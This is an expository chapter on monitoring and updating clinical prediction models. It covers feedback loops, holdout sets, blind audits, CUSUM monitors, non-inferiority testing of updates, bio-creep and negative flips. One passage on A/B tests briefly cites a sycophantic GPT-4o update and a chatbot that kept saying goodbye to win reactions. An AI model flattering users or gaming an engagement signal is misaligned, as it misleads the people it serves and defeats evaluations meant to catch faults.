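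Adding a grader helps only modestly. In this example it reduces the standard error from about 2.5 points, using the 200 human judgements alone, to about 2. Zhang and colleagues found a similar gain when they monitored a small language model that began to receive harder questions. The model's average error passed the limit at step 280. With one true answer per step, the test raised an alarm at about step 530, and adding a grader moved the alarm to about step 500. With GPT-4.1, the strongest grader they tried, the alarm came at about step 450, still about 170 steps after the error passed the limit.

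## Measuring true accuracy when the model shapes its data

People can correct a faulty grader only if they can tell what the right answer was. An expert can tell from a chart whether a patient had sepsis. But if a patient got early antibiotics after an alert and recovered, no expert can tell from the chart whether she would have gone into septic shock without them.

Recorded outcomes are therefore ambiguous once a model is in use. Davis and colleagues followed a readmission model at Vanderbilt for just over four years and tracked the ratio of actual to predicted readmissions. The ratio may have started to fall in the last year, which could mean that the hospital had become better at preventing readmissions or that the model had begun to overestimate the risk. A harmful model can look good for the same reason, as in the radiotherapy example, where the AUC rose while more patients died.

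A hospital may want to know whether a model correctly predicts what would happen under ordinary care, or whether patients do better when doctors use it. Accurate predictions don't establish that patients benefit. *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* (2026) points out that clinicians may modify a recommendation and patients may never receive the planned treatment, so the same model and threshold can have different effects in different places.

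### Why a silent trial can't reveal a loop

Before launch, a hospital can run a model silently, calculating predictions for current patients without showing anyone the results. In the septic shock example, a silent trial would find 60 cases of shock among 100 patients with a predicted risk of 60%, which matches the prediction exactly. After launch, doctors would prevent half of those cases, and the same model would seem to predict twice as many cases as occurred.

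*Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) shows in a causal diagram that a model's score can affect outcomes only after launch, once doctors act on it. A silent trial, in which doctors don't see the scores, therefore can't reveal a feedback loop however long it runs. It can still reveal broken data feeds and provide a baseline for later comparison.

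### Blind review of a random sample

When a model predicts a diagnosis, the most direct way to measure its true accuracy is with an audit sample, a random set of cases that experts diagnose without seeing the model's output. Users' corrections can't replace this sample because they mostly cover false alarms. Someone also has to remove clues to the model's prediction from the chart, such as an antibiotic order placed one minute after an alert.

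The required size depends on the usual error rate p₀ and the higher rate p₁ that the audit should detect:

n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]².

The constants give a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real rise to p₁. For a rise from 10% to 14%, the formula gives about 385 cases.

| Usual error rate | Rate to detect | Cases to review |
| --- | --- | --- |
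| 10% | 20% | 70 |
| 10% | 14% | 385 |
| 10% | 12% | 1,470 |
| 1% | 1.4% | 4,300 |
| 0.1% | 0.14% | 43,500 |

These figures assume the developer knows the usual error rate exactly. If the developer instead estimates it from an earlier audit of the same size, detecting a rise from 10% to 14% takes about 815 cases in each audit.

Measuring how often a model misses cases requires reviewing many charts, because most patients don't have the disease. To detect a rise from 20% to 30% in the share of cases a model misses, a hospital needs about 110 patients who have the disease. To find them, experts must review about 1,100 charts if 10% of patients have the disease, or about 11,000 if 1% do.

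Measuring accuracy within small groups also adds work. A random sample would need 7,700 patients to include 385 from a group that makes up 5% of the total. Sampling each group separately avoids this, but ten such groups would still require 3,850 reviews, or about 7,100 with a Bonferroni correction. At ten minutes a chart, 7,100 reviews would take nearly 1,200 hours, compared with 64 hours for the single audit of 385. Davis and colleagues suggest that small hospitals could pool their monitoring through the networks they already use to exchange records.

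The reviewers also make mistakes. If they mislabel 5% of cases at random, a yes-or-no model with a true error rate of 10% will appear to have an error rate of 14%. A hospital that switched from very careful reviewers to slightly careless ones could therefore see the rise its audit was designed to detect, even if the model had not changed.

An audit can also miss cases if a language model grades outputs and can reject some before anyone sees them. For such systems, *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) recommends that clinicians review random and high-risk samples that include rejected outputs. Checking only accepted outputs would not reveal good ones that the grader had blocked.

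### Withholding the score from some patients

An audit can't recover an outcome that treatment prevented. To learn what would have happened without the model, a hospital can withhold its output from the clinicians treating a random share of patients, known as a holdout set. The model can still calculate these patients' risk, so this is effectively a silent trial that continues after launch.

Suppose 1,000 patients have the worrying readings from the septic shock example, and the hospital withholds the alert for 100 of them. Sixty of the 100 go into shock, which confirms the predicted risk of 60%. Among the other 900, 270 go into shock, or 30%, so the alert halves the risk. The hospital can use the holdout set to measure both the model's accuracy and the alert's benefit, but 30 patients who went into shock in that set would have avoided it with an alert.

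Smaller effects take many more patients to detect. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, study a test that assigns predictions at random and checks whether the outcomes differ. If shares a₀ and a₁ of the two groups have the outcome, each group needs about

N = 3.84 × [2(a₀ + a₁) − (a₀ + a₁)²] / [2(a₀ − a₁)²]

patients. That is 21 per group for rates of 60% and 30%, but 6,600 for 10% and 9%. At this size the expected difference only just reaches significance, so the test would miss it about half the time. An 80% chance of detection takes about twice as many patients. In the paper's simulations, even 10,000 per group were too few when the two rates were nearly equal.

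The same arithmetic applies to showing or hiding a real prediction, which is easier to justify than giving doctors random ones. The test assumes that predictions affect all patients in a similar way. If a model helps some patients and harms others, the two groups being compared could have the same average outcome.

### How many patients to hold out

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues use the holdout set mainly for retraining. The next version learns only from held-out patients, because no score influenced their care. A small set produces an inaccurate model for everyone else, while a large one denies more people a useful score. The total cost is

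ℓ(n) = k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n),

where n of N patients are held out, k₁ is the average cost for a patient without a score, and k₂(n) is the average cost for a patient whose score comes from a model trained on n people.

The paper's example is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy condition that causes high blood pressure. Aspirin can help prevent it. In a region with 80,000 pregnancies a year and a new version of the score every five years, N is 400,000. The best holdout size was 10,271 women, or 2.6% of the total, with 8,172 expected cases of pre-eclampsia over the five years, compared with at least 8,800 without any score. A second method suggested holding out 13,313 women but predicted almost the same number of cases, so the exact size matters little. The paper's figures imply roughly 15 to 35 extra cases among the held-out women. These numbers are illustrative, because the original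 patient data weren't public and the researchers used synthetic data to estimate how accuracy improves with n.

Their analysis also indicates that holding out too many people is generally safer than holding out too few. If the model's squared error falls in proportion to 1/n, the best holdout size grows with the square root of the population, so a population 100 times larger needs a holdout set only ten times larger.

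In a separate simulation, the cost of never updating the model rose as patients' risks drifted, and ordinary retraining did far worse because the model learned from treated patients. Holding patients out kept costs low, except for brief rises while the hospital collected the data. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues conclude that refusing to hold anyone out can be the less ethical choice, since an inaccurate score harms the whole population. That argument is convincing only if risks do drift and the score's benefit depends on its accuracy.

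### Objections to withholding

A doctor treating a held-out patient lacks information that the hospital could provide and believes is useful. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) compares three ways of choosing these patients.

A simple random sample is the most representative and doesn't single out any group, but patients don't choose to be in it. Choosing whole hospitals or districts at random lets each doctor use everything available locally, but it creates a "postcode lottery", and the chosen places may be unusual. Asking for volunteers respects patients' choices, but volunteers differ from other patients, and there may be too few of them. A model trained on them could perform worse for groups that rarely volunteer.

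Chislett and colleagues favour random selection because it benefits the whole population, but accept that withholding a score may ethically require consent. They also argue that consent doesn't justify serious harm, so some holdout sets may be unacceptable even with volunteers. A sepsis alert that halves the rate of shock is a poor candidate for a holdout set. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues suggest that tooth decay is a better one, because it isn't life-threatening and ordinary care often works well. The most effective models are the hardest to withhold, but they also distort their own data the most.

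Even a random holdout set may not show what care was like before the model. Doctors who have seen hundreds of scores may learn which kinds of patients get high ones and apply that to patients without a score. They may also take a missing alert as a sign of low risk, so the screen should make clear that no score is available. Assigning whole hospitals to the holdout set reduces both problems.

Where randomising isn't acceptable, comparing the outcomes of patients just above and just below the alert threshold can partly replace it. If the threshold is 50%, patients with predicted risks of 49% and 51% are very similar, but only those at 51% trigger an alert. This method, called regression discontinuity, estimates the alert's effect near the threshold but not for the sickest patients. It usually assumes that one patient's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome, which may be false if the model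 learns from each patient. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) develops a version for models that keep learning and tests it in simulations of a cardiovascular risk model.

### Reusing the control group of a trial

A hospital may already have suitable data from a trial of the treatment itself. Michigan Medicine, an academic hospital system, phones patients after discharge to prevent readmissions. It wanted to know whether a newer model from Epic predicted readmission better than the LACE index, the score it was using. The calls could change who was readmitted, which would bias the comparison.

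*Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (Chen, Sjoding and Wiens, 2025) used a trial that randomly assigned 1,518 discharged patients to receive a call or not. The standard method gives an unbiased AUC by using only the patients who weren't called, but it ignores the 58% who were. With that method, researchers needed more than 1,000 patients, including 423 who weren't called, to have an 80% chance of confirming Epic's modest advantage.

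Chen and colleagues also use the patients who got a call, in two ways:

1. A model fitted to the control group estimates each called patient's risk without a call. Someone with a 30% risk then counts as 0.3 of a readmitted patient and 0.7 of a patient who wasn't readmitted.
2. A second calculation starts from what happened to the called patients and removes the estimated effect of the call.

The method averages the two resulting AUCs, then combines that average with the AUC from the control group. It reached the same 80% chance with only 200 patients.

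That fivefold saving alone doesn't show that the estimate is right, because simply averaging the AUCs of the called and uncalled patients also needed only about 500 patients, and that average is biased. A test on urinary infections provides better evidence, because laboratory results established the right answer under both treatments. With up to 1,000 patients, the new method ranked 31 models more accurately than using the control group alone, while the simple average ranked them less accurately. The new method's advantage shrank as the sample grew. It also depends on good estimates of each patient's risk and of the treatment's effect.

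The ethics board classed the Michigan trial as quality improvement and waived consent, because the trial randomised a service the hospital already used. Pausing all the calls would also have produced clean data, but the hospital would have had to furlough the callers or find them other work. Either method produces data only for the period when it is used, so neither can be used to detect a decline that begins later.

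### Weighting the patients who went untreated

Without a trial, a developer can try to estimate the missing outcomes with inverse-probability weighting, the correction described earlier for loans. Suppose doctors treat 80 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk ones. Twelve of the 20 untreated high-risk patients go into shock, as do nine of the 90 untreated low-risk patients. The raw rate among the untreated is 21 of 110, or 19%. Weighting counts each untreated high-risk patient five times and each untreated low-risk patient 1.11 times, which gives 70 of 200, or 35%. This is the correct rate without treatment, provided the doctors' choices within each group were unrelated to who would have gone into shock.

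Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues point out in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (2023) that this correction is harder when the model is accurate, because doctors are then more likely to treat everyone it flags, leaving no untreated high-risk patients to weight. A fixed rule, such as phoning everyone with a LACE score above 10, has the same effect. The hospital also needs a preliminary study after launch to learn how doctors decide whom to treat, and the weights will become wrong if doctors' trust in the model changes.

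The paper's simulations of a readmission model show that randomised data aren't always better for monitoring. Randomly assigning follow-up appointments sped up detection when drift affected outcomes with an appointment, but slowed it when drift affected outcomes without one, because randomising left fewer patients without an appointment than ordinary practice did.

A monitor that ignored the effect of treatment was sometimes the fastest to raise an alarm, because measured precision drops as soon as doctors act on the model's predictions, and sometimes among the slowest. The most sensitive method that accounted for treatment looked for overconfident predictions in several patient groups and didn't require weights. Its alarms are harder to interpret because they can come from a very small group or from a model that was poorly calibrated from the start.

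### When untreated patients are enough

Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, identify two conditions under which a hospital can monitor only untreated patients, without weighting them. Their method tracks calibration, for example whether 30% of untreated patients with a predicted risk of 30% have the outcome. It doesn't track the overall error rate, which changes whenever doctors treat a different mix of patients.

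The first condition is that, among patients with the same prediction, doctors' treatment decisions are unrelated to how the patients would fare untreated. This holds if doctors rely only on the prediction. If they also use other recorded information, such as age, the monitor can compare patients who also match on that information.

The second condition allows doctors to use unrecorded information, as long as the resulting bias stays constant. Suppose 30% of all patients with a certain prediction would have the outcome without treatment. Doctors recognise and treat the sickest, so the rate among the untreated is 22%. If the true risk rises to 40% and the rate among the untreated to 32%, the monitor correctly detects a rise of ten percentage points, even though both of its figures are eight points too low.

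The same data would be unsuitable for retraining because the new version would learn a risk of 22% instead of 30%. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues therefore insist on deliberately creating a holdout set rather than using patients who had a score but no treatment.

### A CUSUM with moving limits

The basic CUSUM described earlier compares a running total with a fixed limit. The 2022 method recalculates the limit for each new patient. In its simplest form, it works like this:

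1. Collect the outcomes of a first group of untreated patients, during a period when the model is assumed to be stable, and estimate how often the outcome occurs at each predicted risk.
2. For each later untreated patient i, use only earlier patients to calculate the expected probability pᵢ. Subtract it from the outcome Yᵢ, which is 1 or 0.
3. Add up these differences from every possible starting point s to the current patient t, and keep the largest total, ignoring its sign: C(t) = maxₛ |Σ (Yᵢ − pᵢ)|, summed from s to t.
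4. Simulate the same series of patients many times with random outcomes drawn from the expected probabilities, as if nothing had changed. Set the limit h(t) so that the share of simulated series that have ever crossed it stays within the chosen false alarm rate.
5. Raise an alarm when C(t) exceeds h(t).

The full version multiplies each difference by the patient's predicted risk and other characteristics, which helps it detect a change that affects only some patients. Feng and colleagues call it "score-based" after a statistical quantity called the score, which is unrelated to the model's risk score.

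The limit has to move because the mix of untreated patients changes. Suppose 50 patients have seven more bad outcomes than expected. If each had a 10% risk, chance would typically produce a deviation of about two, so seven is strong evidence of a change. If each had a 50% risk, the typical deviation would be about 3.5, and seven would be much less surprising.

Each patient's outcome can be used for retraining or monitoring, but not both. If the developer retrains the model on an outcome that the monitor has already counted, later predictions depend on that outcome, and the calculated false alarm rate may be wrong. The developer can avoid this by assigning each new patient to either retraining or monitoring, which leaves less data for each.

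In simulations, the method raised too many false alarms when the first group was small, but the false alarm rate approached the intended 10% as that group grew. After a large shift, retraining delayed the median alarm by 80 patients compared with a locked model. After a smaller shift, the monitor raised an alarm in fewer than half of the runs, because retraining often restored the model's calibration first.

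### Too much trust in the model

Feng and colleagues also simulated three levels of trust in the model. With no trust, doctors ignored the prediction. With calibrated trust, they treated patients at a rate equal to the predicted risk. With over-trust, they treated nearly everyone whose predicted risk was above 50% and almost nobody below that.

Doctors' over-trust in the model made little difference to detection when risks changed most at both the high and low ends of the scale. But when the change was concentrated among high-risk patients, over-trust delayed the alarm substantially, because doctors had treated nearly all the patients who could have revealed the change. It may help to warn doctors against relying too heavily on the model, or to withhold its recommendations for some patients.

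The second condition can also fail just when the model is declining. Doctors who suspect a decline may start to rely more on their own observations, which changes the bias among untreated patients. When this change coincided with the decline in the simulation, the chance of detecting the decline fell by 30%.

### Nausea after surgery during COVID-19

The researchers then replayed 2,434 patient records from the University of California, San Francisco. They trained a random forest on data from January 2018 to May 2019 to predict nausea and vomiting after surgery. Patients who received at least two anti-nausea drugs counted as treated. The researchers used 200 patients to set up the monitor, then started it in mid-December 2019 with an intended false alarm rate of 20%.

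The monitor raised an alarm for the locked model in late 2020, and its chart suggested that the change had begun in May. Possible causes included a different mix of surgical patients during the pandemic, the effects of the virus on patients' health, and a change in how the department gave anti-nausea drugs. The drug change could also have altered which patients went untreated. If so, it may have violated the method's assumptions and caused an alarm without any change in the underlying risk.

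A second model was retrained after every ten patients on 40% of the data, with the other 60% reserved for monitoring. Its AUC was 0.59 early in the pandemic and later recovered to 0.63, and the monitor detected no change in calibration. This is encouraging but weak evidence that retraining solved the problem. Splitting the data lengthened the set-up period, so monitoring began only in October 2020, months after the apparent change. Even at an AUC of 0.63, the model ranked patients only slightly better than chance.

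### Keeping an older version running

Comparing a locked model with a retrained one, as in the nausea study, can help distinguish a change in the world from a faulty update. A developer can keep an older version running silently on the same patients as the live one. If both get worse, the patients or the labels have probably changed. If only the live version gets worse, the update is a more likely cause.

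This comparison can be badly misleading if the live version influences the recorded outcomes. In the septic shock example, where successive versions alternate between predicting 60% and 30%, each version looks accurate only when it is not in use. Comparing both versions on held-out patients avoids this problem.

For a diagnosis, blind review solves the problem, and having two versions greatly reduces the number of cases to review. When both versions give the same yes-or-no answer, they are both right or both wrong, so only their disagreements affect which one is more accurate. If they disagree on 5% of cases and the old version is right in 60% of those, its error rate is one percentage point lower. Experts need to review only about 150 disagreements to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, although they can't learn from those cases alone how often both versions are wrong.

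## Testing an update before release

Reviewing disagreements shows which of two versions is more accurate. Before a release, the developer also has to decide whether the new version is good enough to replace the live one. This decision requires test cases that weren't used to build the new version, with labels that don't depend on the live model. Both conditions are easy to break when the data come from users.

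In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, the live model had an error rate of 2% when measured against the hospital's records, but its true error rate was 11%. A perfect new version would disagree with the 90 wrong labels, so its measured error rate would be 9% and it would fail the test.

Choosing a new version and judging it on the same cases tends to overstate its gain. Suppose a developer trains ten candidates that are all exactly as good as the live model, and measures each one's gain with an independent standard error of one point. The highest-scoring candidate will typically look about 1.5 points better than the live model by luck.

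In *BRIDGE*, Sunaryono (2026) measured how often a better validation score misleads developers. In five collections of datasets, he accepted every update that improved the validation score, then checked it on data held back from the start. Between 12.5% and 25.6% of the accepted updates performed the same as or worse than the model they replaced. The share was 38% to 64% when the validation gain was half a point or less, and at most 4% when it was above two points.

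His remedy splits the data into three parts, chooses a candidate update on two of them and tests it on the third, rotating until each part has been used for testing. An update passes only if a cautious estimate of its gain exceeds half a point. This cut the share of false improvements to at most 1.7%, and from 20% to zero on 12 clinical tasks. The method can't correct wrong labels. The updates in the main experiments were new thresholds and mixtures of models, not versions retrained on feedback.

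### From a test set to live users

Developers usually test in stages, starting with stored cases and ending with live users.

| Stage | Feedback faults it can catch | Feedback faults it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed test set with audited labels | Learned labelling errors, forgotten rare cases | Poisoning on a topic outside the test, recent changes in the cases |
| Running unseen beside the live model | Unexpected predictions on current cases | Anything that happens because people act on the output |
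| Small release | Faults that users notice, changes in users' behaviour | Rare harms, loops that take several retrainings to build up |
| A/B test | Effects on any outcome that the developer measures | Faults that raise the measured outcome |

A developer who runs the old and new versions on the same live cases may not need any labels. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) relies on the fact that if two versions disagree on 0.5% of cases, their error rates can't differ by more than half a percentage point. A developer who would accept a one-point rise in error rate can therefore release the new version without labelling anything. In replayed tests, 56% of harmless updates passed this way. Updates that did need labels took a median of 327 when only disagreements were labelled, compared with 2,906 when cases were chosen at random. The paper's main guarantees don't cover calibration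 or the quality of a chatbot's replies.

A low disagreement rate can also hide a large change for a few people. If the disagreement rate is 0.5% and all the disagreements occur in a ward that treats 1% of the patients, the update has changed half of that ward's predictions.

In a small release, the new version goes to a few users or a single ward. People now act on its output, so problems such as alert fatigue can appear, but rare harms probably won't. If a fault affects one user in 10,000, a release to 1,000 users has about a 10% chance of exposing it, and a 95% chance requires about 30,000 users. The new version also supplies little of the next training set at this stage, so a feedback loop is hard to detect.

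Because users are randomly assigned to versions, an A/B test can show that the new version caused a difference in outcomes, but not that the difference is an improvement. A test scored by the signal used in training shares that signal's bias, as OpenAI found when its sycophantic GPT-4o update did well in an A/B test. Similarly, a test scored by heart reactions would have favored the Meta chatbot that kept saying goodbye. It is safer to use a measure that played no part in training, such as blind expert review of a random sample of replies from each version.

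### Ruling out a loss

Many updates change accuracy only slightly, so developers often settle for showing that the new version isn't much worse. This is a non-inferiority test. Let D be the measured gain in accuracy (negative for a loss), σ its standard error and ε the non-inferiority margin, the largest loss that the test will accept. At the 5% level, the new version passes if

D − 1.645σ ≥ −ε.

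A common mistake is to release a version unless the data show significant harm, which amounts to the rule

D + 1.645σ ≥ −ε.

The mistaken rule differs from the non-inferiority test only by a sign, but it becomes easier to pass as the data become noisier. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) gives the example of an update that loses 20 points, with a margin of 5 points and a standard error of 10. The non-inferiority test passes this update less than 0.1% of the time, while the mistaken rule passes it 56% of the time.

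A developer can require a new version to pass a separate test for every group of patients, without a Bonferroni correction. A version that harms one group can be released only if it wrongly passes that group's test, which has at most a 5% chance of happening. In a simulation with 32 groups, Zhang and colleagues made one group's loss slightly larger than the non-inferiority margin. The non-inferiority test released the harmful version in 2.6% of runs, while a rule that blocks release only when harm is statistically significant released it in 99.7%.

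Good versions are also more likely to fail when every group must pass. If each of 32 independent groups has a 90% chance of passing, the chance that all of them pass is only 3%. When Zhang and colleagues tried the method on a small network that reads handwritten digits, with about 36 test images per digit and a 3-point margin, every update failed, including some that had raised average accuracy by 0.7 to 0.9 points.

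The amount of data needed depends on how often the two versions disagree. If they are equally accurate and disagree on 5% of cases, a test with a one-point margin needs about 3,100 cases to have an 80% chance of passing the new version. Experts would have to label only the 155 or so cases on which the versions disagree.

### Ten small losses

If the margin is one percentage point and the developer compares each version only with the previous one, a model that starts at 90% accuracy can fall to 80% after ten accepted updates, each within the margin. This cumulative decline is called bio-creep, a term from drug trials, where a new drug may only need to be nearly as good as the previous one.

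A version that loses a full point passes a 5% test only one time in 20, so ten such losses would take bad luck or many attempts. Smaller losses are more dangerous. In the 3,100-case test above, a version that loses half a point passes about a third of the time. A larger test set makes this worse, because half a point is within the margin and a precise test will almost always pass it. Twenty such updates would also add up to a ten-point loss.

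Comparing every version with the original limits the total loss to one point, but it doesn't protect later improvements. If the model has improved from 90% to 95%, an update that lowers it to 89% is still within the margin.

### Rules for approving a series of updates

*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) looks for rules that would prevent bio-creep if developers could release updates without a regulatory review of each one. In its framework, a new version is acceptable relative to an old one if it is within the margin on every measure and better on at least one.

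Acceptability doesn't carry over from one update to the next. Take a model with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity, and a margin of 5 points:

| Version | Sensitivity | Specificity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 80% | 80% |
| First update | 77.5% | 81.25% |
| Second update | 78.75% | 78.75% |

Each update is acceptable to the version before it, but the second update is worse than the original on both measures.

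The Reset policy tests each new version against the latest approved one, which allows this kind of decline. The Baseline policy tests it against the original, which allows improvements to be lost. Feng and colleagues therefore count an approval as bad if the new version is unacceptable to any version approved earlier. They define two error rates over a window of recent time points:

- The bad approval count is the expected number of bad approvals in the window.
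- The bad approval and benchmark ratios allow more mistakes to a developer who delivers real improvements. A benchmark is an approved version that has tested as better than the previous benchmark. One ratio divides bad approvals by one plus the number of new benchmarks, and the other does the same for versions wrongly named as benchmarks.

The ratios divide by benchmarks because a developer could inflate the number of approvals by switching back and forth between two nearly identical versions.

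One of two techniques that keep these rates below a chosen limit is alpha-investing, which treats the permitted error as a budget. Each test uses part of the budget, and that part becomes available again when the test leaves the window. With a limit of 20% and 20 tests counted at once, each test could use a 1% significance level. Under the policy that controls the ratios, a new benchmark also adds to the budget.

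With gate-keeping, the policy tests a new version against earlier ones in order, from oldest to newest, and stops at the first failure. A version that is unacceptable compared with one or more earlier versions can be approved only if it passes the test against the first of them. The chance of that is no higher than the significance level of a single test, so the policy doesn't have to split that level among the comparisons.

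### What the simulations found

Feng and colleagues simulated a developer who proposes one new version at each time point, with a 5-point margin on both measures. The table gives average sensitivity over 50 runs. Specificity followed a similar pattern.

| Policy | Versions slowly get worse: final | Versions improve and decline in turn: final | Retraining on growing data: average over time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
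| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% |
| Approve everything | not reported | 71.1% | 92.2% |
| Baseline | 77.9% | 74.9% | 84.5% |
| Reset | 71.5% | 80.1% | 84.0% |
| Limit the bad approval count | 77.8% | 79.9% | 82.5% |
| Limit the two ratios | 77.7% | 79.9% | 82.5% |

Reset lost about seven points when the proposed versions were slowly getting worse, and Baseline did badly when quality went up and down. The two policies with error control came close to the best result in both situations.

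Feng and colleagues conclude that this protection sacrifices little performance, which is true in comparison with Baseline and Reset. But when the updates really were improvements, average sensitivity was almost ten points lower than it was with approving everything. All the policies that allowed updates ended that simulation at about 95% sensitivity, so the protection delayed the improvement rather than preventing it. If the model finds a deadly disease, that delay would still harm patients.

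These guarantees assume that the patient population and the source of data don't change. The policies also worked when performance rose and fell over time, as long as the ranking of the versions stayed the same. When the ranking kept changing, the policy that limits the bad approval count ended at 63% sensitivity, compared with 77% for the original model without updates.

A feedback loop can cause this kind of change in ranking. In the septic shock example, where the versions alternate, an approval policy based on recorded outcomes could keep switching between them and count each switch as an improvement.

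### Approving updates while patients change

Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, drops the assumption that the population stays constant. The method runs several approval policies side by side, from approving everything to approving nothing, and gives more weight to those that have recently done well. It can also abstain, giving the doctor no prediction, for a fixed penalty. If the population changes by no more than a known amount between periods, the model's average loss from errors stays below the abstention penalty plus a margin.

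The best fixed policy differed between the four simulated settings. When the learning method could draw on 12 policies, it matched or beat the best fixed policy in each setting.

Feng then replayed ten years of Boston intensive-care records with a model that predicted deaths in hospital and was retrained every quarter. The average loss (lower is better) of a model that never changed rose from 0.08 to 0.10. The learning method kept the average at about 0.08, compared with 0.075 for approving every update, so its protection added little loss. But this was an easy test, because performance drifted slowly and most updates helped.

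The method accounts for changes that the model itself causes. It still needs correct labels for a random sample of patients in every period, so it can't replace the audits and holdout sets described in the previous section.

### How a test set wears out

With each test, the developer learns something about the particular cases in the test set. If a change passes because it happens to suit those cases, the developer keeps it and builds on it. After enough rounds, the model may perform much better on the test set than on new patients.

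Zhang and colleagues simulated a developer who tested 100 candidate updates on the same data, each at the 5% level, and released any that passed. All the candidates were slightly worse than the margin allowed. The developer released a harmful version in 97.5% of runs. Dividing the 5% level by the number of candidates cut this to 3.0%.

That correction assumes that the developer fixes the list of candidates in advance. Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, studied developers who adjust each new version in response to earlier results. Their simulated developer tried 50 changes on a test set of 100 cases, looking for changes that suited that test set. The original model was already the best possible, so every change made it worse. With an ordinary test at the 10% significance level, the developer got at least one inferior version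 approved 75% of the time. By the end, the tests indicated that the AUC had risen by at least 0.02, but it had actually fallen by 0.025 on average.

Feng and colleagues propose telling the developer only whether each version passed, not its score, which reveals much less about the test cases. It also limits the number of possible sequences of results, which makes it possible to correct for multiple testing. With 15 updates that each pass or fail, the developer could end up running any of 32,767 different tests. Dividing a 10% error budget equally among them leaves about 0.0003% for each, so only a very large improvement would pass.

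Two refinements make the test less strict:

- **Alpha-recycling:** when a version passes, its share of the error budget goes to later tests.
- **Pre-specified updates:** the developer describes in advance exactly how future versions will be trained. The closer the real versions stay to that plan, the smaller the correction, because similar models benefit from similar luck on the test set.

In a simulation with 800 test cases and up to 15 tests, the plain correction approved an average of two updates. Recycling raised this to 4.5, and adding a pre-specified plan raised it to 5.5. The final model's average AUC was 0.80 with the plan and 0.75 with the plain correction. The plan also had an advantage in a test on intensive-care records, but a smaller one.

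These methods make a test set last longer, but not indefinitely. Fifteen tests would last Cursor about three days at its fastest release pace. A developer who releases that often needs a steady supply of new test cases and can save some older ones for occasional checks.

### Updates that break what used to work

An update can raise average accuracy and still get cases wrong that the old version got right. Researchers call each of these errors a negative flip. A negative flip may mislead a nurse who has learned when to trust a sepsis alert, or cause errors in software that depends on the model's old behaviour.

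*An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems* (Srivastava, Nushi et al., 2020) uses two scores to measure a new version's compatibility with the old one. Backward trust compatibility is the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. Backward error compatibility is the share of the new version's errors that the old version also made.

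Suppose the old version gets 900 of 1,000 cases right and the new one gets 930, but 20 of the new version's 70 errors are negative flips. Trust compatibility is 880/900, or 98%. Error compatibility is 50/70, or 71%, so users haven't seen more than a quarter of the new version's errors before.

Some flips happen even without new data. Srivastava and colleagues trained a simple credit-risk model twice on the same records, changing only the random starting values and the order of the data. Trust compatibility averaged 94.5% and error compatibility 78.3%. A developer should therefore measure how often two versions trained on the same data disagree before attributing flips to user feedback.

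Wrong labels can make the problem far worse. In another experiment, the researchers retrained a model that reads printed characters on five times as much data, but with a quarter of the labels swapped for some similar characters, such as the digit 0 and the letter o. Overall accuracy rose from 64% to 77%, but accuracy on the digit 0 fell from 89% to 10%. The researchers imagined a company that uses this model to catch fraudulent receipts from sellers with names like "G00gle" and "Nlke". They estimated that the retraining would raise the model's chance of misreading "Nlke" from 55% to 86%.

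They swapped these labels deliberately, but errors that reviewers consistently miss could have a similar effect.

An updated language model can also fail at tasks its predecessor handled correctly. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared successive releases of small open models. When asked for the loudest animal on Earth, Qwen2.5 correctly chose the blue whale, but its successor, Qwen3, chose the howler monkey. In the comparison on one set of programming problems, the older models had each solved between 43 and 125 of the included problems, and each newer model failed 10 to 17 of those its predecessor had solved.

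A developer could keep the old version running and send it the questions that the new one is likely to get wrong, but those questions are hard to recognise. Sheng and Lu found that the new model's confidence was the best guide for multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, while comparing the two versions' probabilities helped more often with harder mathematics and code. No signal worked best for every update, and combining several rarely helped.

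Another option is to penalise new errors during training. In an image-recognition experiment by Srivastava and colleagues, this improved both accuracy and compatibility but didn't fully fix the problems in categories with wrong labels. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) warns that these errors are most likely when an update adds new categories, and proposes training the new model to keep the old model's safety margin between existing categories.

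### Who gets a different answer

*An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates* (Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues, April 2026) examined how retraining affects individual patients. It used four public US datasets covering 496 people under 20 with type 1 diabetes and about 11,300 weeks of glucose readings. The model predicted whether a patient would have a high-risk week, defined as one with more than three episodes in which blood glucose stayed above 250 mg/dL for at least three hours.

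The researchers divided each dataset into six chronological batches, with each patient in only one batch. They compared four strategies: no retraining, retraining on the latest batch, retraining on all past data, and retraining on a random sample of all past data about the size of one batch. They tested each version on the next batch and, separately, on a fixed 10% of patients.

The table shows the average AUC and the gap between groups in the share of high-risk weeks that the model identified. It also shows arbitrariness, which measures how much predictions for the same patient vary between models trained on different random resamples of the data.

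| Training data | AUC | Gap by sex | Gap by age | Gap by carer's education | Gap by income | Arbitrariness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No retraining | 0.59–0.62 | 21 points | 16 points | 25 points | 19 points | 0.10–0.11 |
| Latest batch | 0.60–0.61 | 13 points | 17 points | 20 points | 19 points | 0.11 |
| Sample of all past data | 0.64–0.65 | 17 points | 13 points | 15 points | 17 points | 0.09–0.10 |
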